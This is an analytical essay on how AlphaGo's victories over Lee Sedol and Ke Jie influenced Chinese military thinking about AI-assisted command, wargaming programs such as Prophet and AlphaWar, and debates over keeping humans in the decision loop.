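# How AlphaGo influenced Chinese military thinking about AI and command

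## AlphaGo, and how the Chinese military thought about command before it

AlphaGo is a computer program built by DeepMind, Google's London-based artificial intelligence (AI) company, to play Go, a board game of Chinese origin. It beat Lee Sedol of South Korea in 2016 and Ke Jie of China in 2017, the leading players of their time. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, studied these results much as it would study a foreign war. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology, wrote in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) that the PLA's thinking about military AI had been "influenced not by a war but by a game". How far that is true depends on what AlphaGo could do and what Chinese officers already believed about command.

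### The matches

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion from 2013 to 2015. The program won all five games of their formal match, played between 5 and 9 October 2015. Silver, Huang and colleagues published the result in January 2016 in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. No program had previously beaten a professional at the full game without a handicap, and experts had thought this was at least a decade away. However, Fan was a 2-dan professional, and the highest professional rank is 9 dan.

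AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan player with 18 world titles, 4–1 in a match for a million-dollar prize, held in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a running account by DeepMind's chief executive, records that the program clinched the match by winning the first three games, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the last after 280 moves. Google estimated that tens of millions of people in China watched the live streams, and counted 200 million page views for the match's hashtag on Sina Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service.

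Ke Jie played AlphaGo in May 2017 in Wuzhen, a town west of Shanghai. By then a newer version of the program had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Ke lost 3–0. Only the first game was close enough to need the score counted, according to the International Go Federation's *The Curtain comes down on Ke jie-AlphaGo Match*, and Ke resigned the third at move 209. The South China Morning Post's *AlphaGo vanquishes world's top Go player, marking AI's superiority over human mind* reported that Ke called the program "like God" and conceded that he would never beat it. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from play.

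Few people in China saw this second match live. A leaked instruction to Chinese media, which Quartz quoted from a website that tracks censorship, banned any live coverage, including text commentary. An editor at a Shanghai streaming platform told Quartz that her company received the ban on 19 May, four days before the first game, and had to call its staff back from Wuzhen. McDonald (2017) reported for the Associated Press that censors also blocked Google's own broadcast. McDonald found little coverage in Chinese newspapers and broadcasts, while Kania describes extensive coverage in official media. The leaked instruction applied to live coverage, so it would not have barred reports written after a game.

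The most likely reason for the order is Google's involvement. The company had closed its Chinese search site in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and cyberattacks, and *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) describes the awkwardness of a broadcast with its logos visible. A Chinese champion's defeat by a foreign machine could also have embarrassed the leadership. PLA scholars were already studying AlphaGo and had held a workshop on the Seoul match in April 2016.

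### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Nothing is hidden or left to chance, so a computer could in principle work out perfect play by following every possible sequence of moves to its end, but there are too many sequences to do this in practice. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That gives roughly $250^{150}$, or $10^{360}$, possible sequences, compared with about $10^{124}$ in chess.

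Chess programs look a limited distance ahead and then score the position. Adding up the value of the remaining pieces gives a fair first estimate in chess, but Go has no comparably simple method. Tian (2016), a Facebook researcher who had built a rival program, explained the problem to Chinese readers in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo*, two months after the Seoul match. He described how earlier programmers estimated the value of a position by playing it out quickly to the end, without considering alternatives. These playouts, or rollouts, had brought programs to a strong amateur level but no further.

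DeepMind added two neural networks, one to cut down the number of moves worth examining and one to judge positions without playing them out.

The policy network proposes moves by assigning a probability to every legal move in a given position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, until it could predict the human expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. Tian compared its play to the moves a master makes without stopping to think, because its moves take the whole board into account but it does not evaluate what a move is worth.

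The value network supplies that judgement. To train it, DeepMind first made a stronger policy network by having a copy play against earlier versions of itself and adjusting it to favour moves that led to wins. The improved copy then played itself 30 million times. The researchers took one position from each game and trained the value network to predict who would win from there. They used only one because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone but share the same result. When the team trained on whole games, the network memorised outcomes and did badly on new positions.

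Tree search puts the two together. The program builds a branching record of possible continuations from the current position, and adds to it by running simulated games one after another. At each branching point in a simulation it picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q + u, \qquad u \propto \frac{P}{1 + N}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of all earlier simulations that passed through the move, $P$ is the probability that the policy network gave it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has visited it. The term $u$ is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely visited. Suppose two moves have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10, and the constant of proportionality is 1. Their bonuses start at 0.40 and 0.10. After nine visits to the first move, its bonus has dropped to 0.04, and the search will try the second move unless the first has an average result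 more than 0.06 better. So the search follows the policy network's suggestions early on and its own results later.

When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the record, the program scores it with the value network and with one fast rollout to the end of the game, then averages the two scores. It passes the average back up the branch, updating $Q$ and $N$ for every move along the way. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move the search has visited most. Silver, Huang and colleagues found that this combined version won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two scoring methods. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov.

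The rule helps to explain move 37 of the second game, the most famous move of the Seoul match. Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo had made a mistake, and DeepMind's data put the chance of a human playing there at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026) recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where the program needed it. A low probability from the policy network delays a move's first visits, but if those visits go well, $Q$ rises and the search keeps returning to that move. So although the policy network was trained on human games, AlphaGo could still choose a move that looked absurd by the standards of those games. Observers expected speed and accuracy from a computer, but they were struck that it produced a good move no professional would have thought of.

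The same rule plausibly explains AlphaGo's one defeat. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game was also a 1-in-10,000 choice by the same data, and the policy network in Tian's program ranked it 31st. Tian suggested that AlphaGo's search had explored the move too little for the same reason, and had not read deeply enough when Lee played it. The value network may also have been at fault. For ten or more moves afterwards, AlphaGo kept estimating that it was comfortably ahead, so its own estimates gave no warning that Lee's unusual move had led it into error.

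Tian also cautioned against treating AlphaGo as a general system. A professional can adjust to a new opponent after a few games, or to a larger board after a few dozen, while the program would need many new examples. He wrote that Go AI would not exist without the games people had accumulated over many centuries. DeepMind had announced that it would try to train a program from scratch, which Tian expected to be extremely difficult.

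In October 2017, about a year and a half after AlphaGo defeated Lee, DeepMind's Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program was given only the rules and started by playing random moves. It used a single network to propose moves and judge positions, and it did not use rollouts. After each game the program played against itself, the researchers adjusted the network to match more closely the moves the search had favored and the eventual winner. A better network improved the search, which in turn gave the network better examples to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the gain to the method no longer being bound by the limits of human knowledge. The method still needed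 exact rules so that the program could play millions of games and determine with certainty who had won each one.

### What the PLA already thought about command

Chinese interest in using computers for command is decades older than AlphaGo. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) traces it to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai set up a pilot project in "command automation" in the missile force. The PLA began extending the work to the rest of the military in 1978, but progress was slow because Chinese computing and communications were backward. The 1991 Gulf War and NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo then showed Chinese officers what an opponent with networked sensors and weapons could do.

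The PLA's answer was informatized warfare (信息化), meaning warfare built on information technology and networks. It required command information systems, the networks and software commanders use to receive information and give orders. The first systems were fragmented, and the services could not easily share data. In the 2000s, the Informatization Department of the PLA's General Staff oversaw a common platform to replace them.

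In 2015, Major General Wang Kebin, a director of that department, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* that the process had gone from digitalization to the networking of systems and was now heading toward "intelligentization". This account follows Kania's summary in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化* (2017), whose title lists Wang's three stages. The PLA's term "intelligentized warfare" (智能化) comes from the last of these and refers to a stage in which AI is as central as information technology was before. The PLA wanted this partly because networks had given it more data than it could readily use, and AI might be able to process that data at machine speed.

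Wang wrote this about a year before the Seoul match, and similar ideas appeared in Chinese newspapers before the match too. In December 2015 the *People's Daily* carried an article on Liu Zhong, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, under a headline about creating an "external brain" for command and control. On 28 January 2016, the date of the *Nature* issue that carried the AlphaGo paper, the *PLA Daily* published Pang Hongliang's "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn". The PLA therefore cannot have got the term "intelligentization", or the expectation of a military revolution, from AlphaGo.

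A good part of that expectation came from the United States. Kania cites Pang's article as a sign of how closely the PLA was following the Third Offset, a US Defense Department strategy to restore the American lead over rival powers through AI, robotics and autonomous systems. The first two "offsets" had relied on nuclear weapons and then on precision-guided weapons. The PLA had fallen behind in the earlier shift to information technology and feared a second "generational gap" (Kania 2017, *Battlefield Singularity*). American planners spoke of pairing human judgement with machine speed, and PLA writers borrowed much of this vocabulary.

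Deep Green was the American project closest to the problem of command. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran it in the 2000s to build software that would generate possible courses of action for a commander, predict how each might turn out and update the assessment as the battle went on. The aim was to decide faster than the enemy could respond. PLA writers knew that idea well from US Air Force colonel John Boyd's OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Deep Green resembles AlphaGo in that both propose options and play them forward before choosing. But the extensive Chinese analysis of Deep Green that Kania cites is a July 2016 lecture by Major General Hu Xiaofeng, a senior PLA wargaming specialist. He gave it four months after Lee's defeat, so it is weaker evidence for what the PLA thought before then.

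The PLA also had less combat experience than the American forces it measured itself against. China's last major war was its short invasion of Vietnam in 1979, and by 2016 few serving officers had commanded in combat. The PLA made up for this by studying other countries' wars and relying heavily on simulation and wargames, rule-based contests in which players make commanders' decisions. Its military theorists also held that "technology determines tactics". This background made the PLA more likely than most institutions to treat the result of a game as evidence about war.

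The Chinese military's leaders also had doubts about their officers. Under Xi Jinping, who took over the Party and the military in 2012, official military media took up the phrase "five incapables" (五个不会) to describe commanders who could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make an operational decision, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. Software that could assess a situation and compare plans might help with several of these failings, which new equipment alone would not fix.

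Kania writes that PLA leaders tend to keep authority at the top, and that information technology had made this worse by letting senior commanders bypass several levels to direct individual units, a practice called "skip-echelon command". She suggests that AI could appeal to such leaders as a way around subordinates they did not trust. But it would still need skilled people to run it, and leaders reluctant to delegate to their own officers might be no more willing to delegate to a machine.

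## What Chinese officers argued from the matches

On 18 March 2016, three days after the last game in Seoul, Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College published "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game" on the military's news website. Chen expected AI to speed up combat until human minds could no longer keep pace, and expected machines to do most of the fighting. English-language readers know his article and most later ones through Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, which summarises them and quotes only short phrases.

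Soon after the Lee match, participants from the PLA's National Defense University, National University of Defense Technology and Academy of Military Science attended a workshop on the match and the "intelligentization" of command. The academy advises the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA. The journal *China Military Science* published a summary, which Kania dates to 2 April. Kania cites it as evidence that the PLA feared another "generational gap" with the US military. AlphaGo was a commercial program, but its owner was American. The participants' affiliations are good evidence that the match interested people who advise China's top commanders, but not that the commanders agreed with them.

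In July 2016 the military scholars Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya wrote in the same journal about the new challenges that "intelligentization" posed for command. Kania cites them on the growing need for fast thinking in battle, which could lead commanders to rely more on AI, but she does not give their reasoning.

Two more articles appeared in January 2017. Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, wrote "Will Artificial Intelligence Command Future Wars?" Kania cites Yuan for the view that AlphaGo was a turning point because AI had shown that it could do analysis as complex as war requires, and might contribute something beyond human ability. Eleven days later the *PLA Daily* published "Artificial Intelligence Opens the Door to Intelligentized Warfare", by Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, Wang Jingling and Li Daguang. The article described data as the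 strategic resource of the information age, and predicted that AI would run unmanned weapons, support commanders' decisions and extend human stamina and intellect. Zhu's contribution is uncertain because Kania's article for The Strategy Bridge credits only Li.

Zhu was more cautious in an English article for the state newspaper *China Daily* on 5 June 2017. *AI and the next revolution in military defense* opens with AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie as a sign of AI's coming importance, but is mostly about the dangers. Zhu expected AI to make wars quicker and crueller. He warned that an enemy could hack an AI system and make it kill innocent people, and that investigators might struggle to decide whether the commander, the programmer or someone else was to blame. He called for an international law on AI weapons. His tone may have changed partly because he was writing for foreign readers.

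### From the board to the battlefield

Three days after Zhu's article, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao asked in the *PLA Daily* whether AI would replace commanders. They also gave the plainest version of an analogy that much of this writing relies on. In Kania's translation, "the board may be likened to the battlefield", the game to the art of war, and the player to a commander planning strategy.

Chinese officers argued, in points spread across several articles, that a computer can take part in command. They reasoned that Go resembles war, and that people had believed playing it well took intuition and a sense of strategy, which computers lacked. A computer then beat the best human players.

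Go resembles war only partly. Both have two opponents, reward planning across several local fights at once, and offer far too many options to calculate. But Go players see the whole board, take turns, command identical stones and obey fixed rules, and luck plays no part. According to Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, even wargames differ from Go and similar contests in their unequal sides, more realistic randomness and high-risk decisions. Because wargames simplify war, war itself must differ from Go even more.

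A commentator in *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, had raised this objection on 16 March 2016, before Chen Hanghui's article came out. The commentator wrote that AI was advancing fastest in closed systems, such as production lines and Go. Professional players thought AlphaGo was weak in open, complex positions, and the commentator noted that human society is the largest open, complex situation of all. The commentary was about governing a society, but its argument applies at least as well to war.

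The matches provide better evidence about intuition. A 2016 report in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review* stated the usual view, that a player's intuition and insight could be decisive in Go. The Seoul match fairly tested whether a computer could manage without them. According to the commentary in *Science and Technology Daily*, the match overturned the belief that computers were strong in local calculation but weak at judging the whole position. This matters for command because the first failing attributed to PLA officers in the "five incapables" is an inability to judge a situation. But AlphaGo demonstrated good judgement only in a game it had practised millions of times.

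By the summer of 2017, a machine had clearly surpassed the best humans at Go. But when Chen wrote and the workshop met, the evidence was still five games against one leading player, who had won one of them.

The conclusion about command therefore depends on the analogy between Go and war, and the victories don't strengthen that analogy. But many people who had been confident that machines couldn't exercise strategic judgement had been wrong about Go, so they had reason to be less confident about war. That is a good argument for building a command program and testing it, though it doesn't show that the program would work. Kania reports that PLA researchers were already concerned about the scarcity of operational data for training such a program. Full data is hard for a military to collect on its own forces, and harder to get on an enemy's.

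The PLA had been working on "intelligentized" command before the Seoul match, and Chen Yufei and Zhou published their comparison more than a year after the workshop. They may have been using the analogy to explain a conclusion that many of their colleagues had already reached, rather than to persuade them of it.

### What they wanted AI to do

After AlphaGo, PLA writers saw four main uses for AI: advising commanders, evaluating plans, analysing intelligence and giving troops harder opponents in training. The matches are much better evidence for some of these uses than for others.

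Evaluating plans is the military task closest to what AlphaGo does, which is to play possible moves forward and compare the results. According to Kania, PLA writers thought AI could model an operation, simulate how it would unfold and improve the plan. AlphaGo could rely on its simulated games because it had the exact rules of Go. A military program would need a model of how the enemy fights, and a mistake in that model could distort how it compares every plan.

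An AI adviser would recommend actions to the commander during the battle. PLA writers hoped this would shorten the command cycle and make up for human physical and psychological weaknesses. The CMC's Joint Staff Department cited AlphaGo in support of the idea in August 2016. But the Seoul match also showed how hard such advice could be to use. AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake but was one of its best, and its estimated chance of winning stayed high after Lee Sedol's move 78 had put it in trouble. A commander would have to distinguish good advice that looks wrong from bad advice given with high confidence before knowing the outcome.

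Intelligence analysis is the application least connected to Go. PLA writers expected deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to help the military handle its glut of data, for instance by searching satellite images faster. AlphaGo was a famous success for deep learning, but unlike playing Go, finding a vehicle in a photograph doesn't involve planning against an opponent.

After Ke Jie's defeat, a *PLA Daily* commentary of 15 June 2017 urged the military to use AI in combat training. PLA exercises had tended to follow a script. A program that invented tactics, as AlphaGo had, would confront officers with situations they hadn't rehearsed, even when shortages of supplies or maintenance limited field exercises. Training is probably the best supported of the four uses by the matches, which pitted a person against an unfamiliar kind of opponent. It is also the use in which a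 mistake by the machine does the least harm.

### The battlefield singularity

Chen Hanghui's article looked well beyond these uses to a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), when combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. As Kania summarises the argument, AI and the closer integration of people with machines allow faster decisions, and the side that decides faster can seize the initiative. Each side then has a reason to speed up further, until there is no time for a person to approve each action.

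Military writers classify human control of machines by the person's place in the decision loop. A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene, but the machine acts without waiting for permission. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts without supervision. Chen expected commanders to move from in the loop to on it, keeping ultimate authority but taking no part in individual combat decisions. Chen also expected intelligent machines to become the main fighters, while people remained as planners, administrators and commanders.

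PLA writers could point to real wars for evidence that combat was accelerating. The *PLA Daily* (2021) listed how long the OODA loop had taken in successive conflicts: about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003, and close to real time in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. The last entry refers to drones that find and strike their targets, so the list seems to measure how quickly a military can hit something it has found. The figures don't show that campaign planning, a different kind of decision, has sped up at the same rate.

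AlphaGo adds very little to the argument about the singularity, which is a claim about the speed of machine decisions. AlphaGo and Lee had the same amount of time on the clock, and AlphaGo won by choosing better moves, so the match was evidence about the quality of machine decisions. The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are American, and Chinese military research was using them before the match. Kania cites an article on drones from 2010 as an example.

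Supervision by a commander on the loop may also be little more than a formality, because combat that is too fast for a person to approve each action may be too fast for that person to notice a mistake and stop it. Kania thought the speed argument implied that a human in the loop could become a liability. She found PLA writers openly discussing combat with humans out of the loop, but she doubted that they agreed about it and didn't expect the PLA to move to full autonomy soon.

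Yuan Yi later offered a more careful division of labour. The source for it is a Japanese survey of Chinese military writing, Iida Masafumi's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Military as Seen by the People's Liberation Army* (2020). In April 2019 Yuan and two colleagues separated command into three levels:

- At the tactical level, AI would take the central role. Air defence, missile defence and network defence should have automated command, because a slow human response could mean defeat. People should still directly command operations that are politically sensitive or take place in complex surroundings.
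- At the campaign level, some authority over planning, choosing targets and allocating resources would pass to AI.
- At the strategic level, people should decide when to start and end a war, whom to appoint and how to control weapons of mass destruction. This should remain so however good AI becomes.

This fits the evidence better than one singularity for all of warfare, since the need for speed is clearest in tasks such as missile defence. Iida found no consensus on how to share decisions between people and machines, although many writers wanted people to keep the high-level ones. In public, the defence ministry also insists on human control. Jiang Bin, a ministry spokesman, warned in March 2026 against giving algorithms power over life and death. He was answering a question about American military operations, so his remarks are weak evidence of how the PLA designs its own systems.

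### Who would be in charge

By the autumn of 2017, some PLA writers thought the enthusiasm for AI had gone too far. In "Cool Thinking on Hot Artificial Intelligence", published on 29 September, Li Renbo and Huang Jin argued, according to Kania, that AI is not "all powerful" and that the PLA should choose how to use it according to actual military needs. Other Chinese specialists held that the art of command requires creativity and ingenuity, which machines could not yet supply.

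Zhu wrote in *China Daily* that AI "may never" replace human ingenuity. A longer version in Sixth Tone, *How AI Will Kickstart a National Defense Revolution*, has "will never" instead. The stronger wording implies that the PLA should design command systems around a permanent human role, while the weaker wording leaves open that this role could shrink as the technology improves. AlphaGo's unexpected moves make the stronger claim hard to defend for Go, but they don't show whether it holds in war.

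Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, was among the most senior officers to take a position. In March 2017 he predicted that AI would cause a profound military revolution and warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Yet he thought the highest form of intelligence would combine human and machine. Kania observes that PLA writers had mostly borrowed such concepts from the United States without defining them clearly. In her account, Liu doesn't specify who decides when the human and the machine disagree. By 2020 the writers in Iida's survey were still using several terms for joint human-machine decisions.

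The PLA's centralised command culture complicates the question of whether to keep a human in the loop. Kania suggested in The Strategy Bridge in June 2017 that leaders' distrust of their subordinates could make the PLA readier than other militaries to do without one. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, an army commander, had argued in March that big data would make command more "scientific" and the battlefield more transparent. Leaders who believe this may prefer a computer's assessment to a junior officer's.

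In her November report, Kania gave more weight to an opposing concern, the same leaders' fear of losing control to a machine. Because the PLA is the Communist Party's army, an unpredictable program is a political risk as well as a military one. Kania gives a civilian example from 2017, when the technology company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party.

The two pulls conflict less if they apply to different levels of command. Under Yuan's scheme, AI would take over decisions that junior officers largely make now, and the leadership would keep the strategic ones. That could suit a centralised military. But Dong Jianmin, writing in a Chinese defence newspaper in 2019, expected that "intelligentized" warfare would make it impractical for the high command to direct units down to the lowest level. According to Iida, Dong argued that the human brain can't process battlefield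 information fast enough, so decisions that depend on commanders alone will come too late.

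## Applying AlphaGo's methods to military wargames

Wargaming is the military activity most like Go. The Taiwanese defence analyst Hsieh (2021) notes in *From Chess to Warfighting* that both have pieces, a board and objective rules for deciding an exchange. In both, players assess the position, make a plan, carry it out and review the result. A computer wargame also keeps score, and a program can play it as often as training requires.

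Wargames were the PLA's usual substitute for combat experience. According to *Learning Without Fighting*, a 2019 China Brief article by Kania, one lesson Chinese strategists drew from AlphaGo was that AI could devise better tactics than a person in a game comparable to a wargame.

### Hu Xiaofeng's two problems

Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who lectured on the American Deep Green project in July 2016, was by then an experienced builder of wargames at the PLA's National Defense University. He had promoted computer wargaming there since 2007, and the university launched its first system around 2014, according to slides by Kania, also called *Learning without Fighting* (2019). The PLA therefore had computer wargames before AlphaGo became public, but it lacked a good computer player. Hsieh explains that the computer side in such games usually follows rules that experts wrote in advance, and copes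 badly with anything they did not foresee.

Hu wrote several papers in 2016 on how computers could help commanders. One drew lessons from Deep Green, which Chinese technical journals had been discussing since at least 2013. *Challenges and trends in intelligent military information system* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2016), which Hu co-wrote, covered deep learning, threat evaluation and situation assessment. The group submitted it at the end of June, three and a half months after the Seoul match. In *Wargaming*, Hu and Luo (2016) presented wargames as an aid to decisions about complex systems.

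Hu, He Xiaoyuan and Tao Jiuyang discussed the matches in a 2017 paper, "AlphaGo's Breakthrough and Challenges of Wargaming". According to a survey of wargame AI by Yin and colleagues, Hu thought the hard part of wargaming was simulating intelligent human behaviour. He summarised the difficulties in five slogans: turning the false into the true, the coarse into the fine, the dead into the living, the still into the moving, and nothing into something. He then reduced them to two problems, understanding the battlefield situation and deciding correctly what to do next.

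AlphaGo's value network judged positions, while its policy network and tree search chose moves. The "five incapables," the PLA's list of its commanders' shortcomings, includes the inability to judge a situation and the inability to make operational decisions.

### What breaks when the method leaves the board

Yin and colleagues compare games by six features that make decisions hard for a program. Go has two of them: a long series of decisions, and strategies that can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The computer game StarCraft II adds hidden information and units that must cooperate. Wargames have all four, plus unequal sides and chance events with severe consequences.

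Cooperation is difficult partly because the number of possible combinations of actions grows rapidly with the number of units. In a small hypothetical wargame where a player commands ten units with 20 possible actions each, there are $20^{10}$ combinations, or about $10^{13}$, every turn. A Go player has about 250 moves. AlphaGo's policy network gave a probability to every legal move, which no program can do for ten trillion of them. A program could instead choose an action for each unit separately, but it would then have to learn which units contributed to a win. Yin and colleagues add that units take different lengths of time to finish their actions, while the usual training methods assume that they act in step.

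AlphaGo's search also starts from a known position, which a wargame player doesn't have. Suppose the enemy has hidden five different units on a map of 100 hexes, with at most one in each. The units could be placed in 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96, or about 9 billion, ways. By comparison, Yin and colleagues estimate that a player in two-player no-limit poker, where a program has beaten top professionals, faces an average of about 1,000 situations that they can't tell apart. Scouting would rule out many of the 9 billion placements, but the program would still need a move that works reasonably well against the rest, and it would have to consider what that move reveals to the enemy.

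Simultaneous action causes a different problem. Go players take turns, so each can see the opponent's last move before replying. In a wargame where both sides act at once, there may be no single best move. A commander who always defends the northern road invites an attack from the south, and may do better to vary the defence unpredictably. Programs that train against themselves can also cycle between strategies, learning to beat their latest version while forgetting how to beat an earlier one.

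DeepMind faced this problem with AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, and dealt with it by keeping old strategies as training opponents. Hsieh reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server in 2019, so hidden units and simultaneous moves don't by themselves make the approach fail. However, StarCraft's designers keep its sides roughly equal, and there are many recorded human matches to learn from.

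Wargame designers often make the sides unequal on purpose. In some scenarios that Yin and colleagues describe, Red is weaker but has better reconnaissance, while Blue has more tanks. If a program trains both sides the same way, the weaker side may lose so often that it learns little. The obvious remedy is to train the two sides differently, but when Yin and colleagues finished their survey in 2021, they knew of no published work that had solved the problem for wargames.

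Chance makes the result of any one game a less reliable guide to good play. An attack in these wargames depends on two dice and a series of tables, and can destroy a squad, pin it down or have no effect. Lost units do not come back, and in games between experts the loss of one often decides the result. Very similar positions can therefore end in victory or defeat through luck alone, so a value network must be trained on more games to evaluate them accurately. Distinguishing a plan that wins 55% of the time from one that wins 50% takes about 800 games of each for the difference in win rates to be twice its standard error.

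The PLA is short of game records. Yin and colleagues list the scarcity of expert data among the obstacles for wargame AI. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, Chang (張, 2026), a retired Taiwanese colonel, links the shortage to the PLA's lack of combat. He contrasts the PLA with American forces, whose sensors collect more than 22 terabytes of data a day. Contests can supply records of human play, but records of students and officers playing a wargame are poor evidence of how an American admiral would fight.

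A program can avoid the need for human games by playing itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. This takes a lot of computing power. AlphaStar's training used 50,400 CPUs as well as specialised chips. A more basic problem is that the program becomes an expert on the simulator, whose rules are estimates of things like a radar's range or how often a missile hits. Over millions of games, a program will tend to find whatever tactics the rules reward, including ones that work only because an estimate is wrong. Hsieh notes that designers also revise the rules as weapons and doctrine change. These revisions could leave a trained program out of date.

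Better algorithms and more computing power can help with most of these obstacles, but they can't correct a wrong estimate in the simulator. For that, the PLA would need evidence from exercises or from other countries' wars.

### Prophet's 7–1

In September 2017 the China Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, co-sponsored the first national forum on AI and wargaming. The Joint Operations Academy of Hu's university hosted it. The forum introduced CASIA-Prophet 1.0 (先知), a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a civilian body. Prophet beat human teams 7–1 with no human help during play, and in December it beat what Kania calls top teams 3–1, according to China Brief.

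If the first result came from eight independent games, a player no better than its opponents would score 7–1 or 8–0 only 3.5% of the time. The same calculation gives 31% for the December result and 19% for AlphaGo's 4–1 against Lee Sedol. Judged by score alone, Prophet's first result was stronger evidence than AlphaGo's that the machine was the better player. But Lee was among the best players in the world, and it isn't clear how good Prophet's opponents were. Kania calls them human teams. Chang describes a combined team of senior staff officers that lost by a wide margin in a 2017 match called "Sai Zhuge" after a famous strategist of ancient China. This was probably the same event. The forum took place around the finals of a national wargame contest, so the opponents could also have been finalists.

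The scenario was most likely a small land battle. Kania writes that the developers first tried Prophet at the 2017 national contest. The contest's software, Iron Armored Assault Group, simulates tactical attack and defence on several kinds of terrain and lets people play against machines. Hsieh instead connects Prophet with Mozi, a wargame that simulates joint operations by land, sea and air forces. That may be true of a later version of Prophet, since the contest did not adopt a civilian edition of Mozi until 2019.

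Neither Kania nor Chang says whether the 7–1 score counted games, rounds or opposing teams, or which side Prophet played. The sides were unequal, so if Prophet always had the stronger force, that advantage could explain much of the score. A fair test would have each player fight the same battle from both sides and would report the results for each side separately.

There is also no good evidence that Prophet worked like AlphaGo, and it may have owed more to AlphaGo's fame than to its method. Chang reports that some in China regard Prophet as the military's AlphaGo and that it can use past data and models of behaviour to estimate where hidden units are, but he doesn't explain how its developers trained it. Yin and colleagues, who work at the institute that built Prophet, write that most programs in Chinese wargame contests since 2017 have relied on human knowledge. Programmers collect the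 tactics of good players and write them down as rules for each situation. Zidong Zhijian 2.0, a later program from the same institute, follows this approach and is organised around the OODA loop.

In April 2018, the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, a state rocket developer, ran a similar contest in which its "AI commander", Xiao Yi, beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University 6–2. If the two sides were equally skilled, Xiao Yi would do at least that well 14% of the time. The host had built Xiao Yi, and the opponents came from civilian institutions, so the match is weak evidence of how the program would do against trained officers.

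### War Skull and AlphaWar

The PLA's National University of Defense Technology developed War Skull (战颅), and its second version played in the fourth national wargame contest in 2020. Chang reports that its builders combined hand-written knowledge with several kinds of machine learning, and trained it on games between people and games against itself. From what is known about Prophet, War Skull is closer to the original AlphaGo, which also learned first from human games and then from self-play.

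Chang describes a battle in which Blue fighters tried to overwhelm the defences of a fleet controlled by War Skull II. Without human orders, War Skull II divided the defence between the ships and its remaining aircraft, and used decoys to make Blue waste ammunition. This was more complicated than a small land battle, but Chang gives no win rate, so it could be the best result of many. He also repeats a claim that War Skull took part in the PLA's Joint Sword-2024 exercise around Taiwan and in coast guard patrols near Kinmen. That claim needs better support, because his source is an online commentary and he is urging Taiwan's navy to respond to the threat.

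AlphaWar, from the Institute of Automation, is the wargame program most directly linked to AlphaGo. Its developers named it after DeepMind's program and trained it with the same broad combination of learning from examples and self-play. They also tried to keep its strategies varied, so that an opponent could not beat it by countering a single plan.

Chen reported in the South China Morning Post in 2023, in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human*, that AlphaWar had passed a "Turing test" in which experienced players who had played many rounds with or against it could not identify it as a machine. Yin and colleagues, whose paper was Chen's source, date the test to 2020 and submitted the paper in June 2021. They do not give the number of judges or the rate of correct guesses.

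Passing such a test shows that a program plays like a person, not that it plays well. AlphaGo might have failed it at move 37. Learning from human games pushes a program towards human-looking moves, so AlphaWar's success is partly to be expected. Playing like a person is useful in military exercises, where a Blue Force should behave like a human enemy. But the program would have to play like an American or Taiwanese commander, and AlphaWar's judges were comparing it with the players they knew.

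AlphaWar's developers had players and experts rate it and the top-ranked human in a test competition on weapons use, terrain, coordination between units, strategy and reaction speed. Chen reports that AlphaWar trailed the best humans in coordination and weapons use. The weakness in coordination is unsurprising, because the number of options grows quickly when several units must act together.

Yin and colleagues concluded that wargame AI was still some distance from a breakthrough like AlphaGo's, although some programs had reached professional level in particular scenarios. The published reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) experiments they cite were very small. One used equal forces of tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, and another a symmetrical fight between two tanks. These experiments avoided unequal sides, which they considered one of the main difficulties. Their assessment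 is five years old and a poor guide to what a Chinese laboratory could build today, because AI has improved greatly since.

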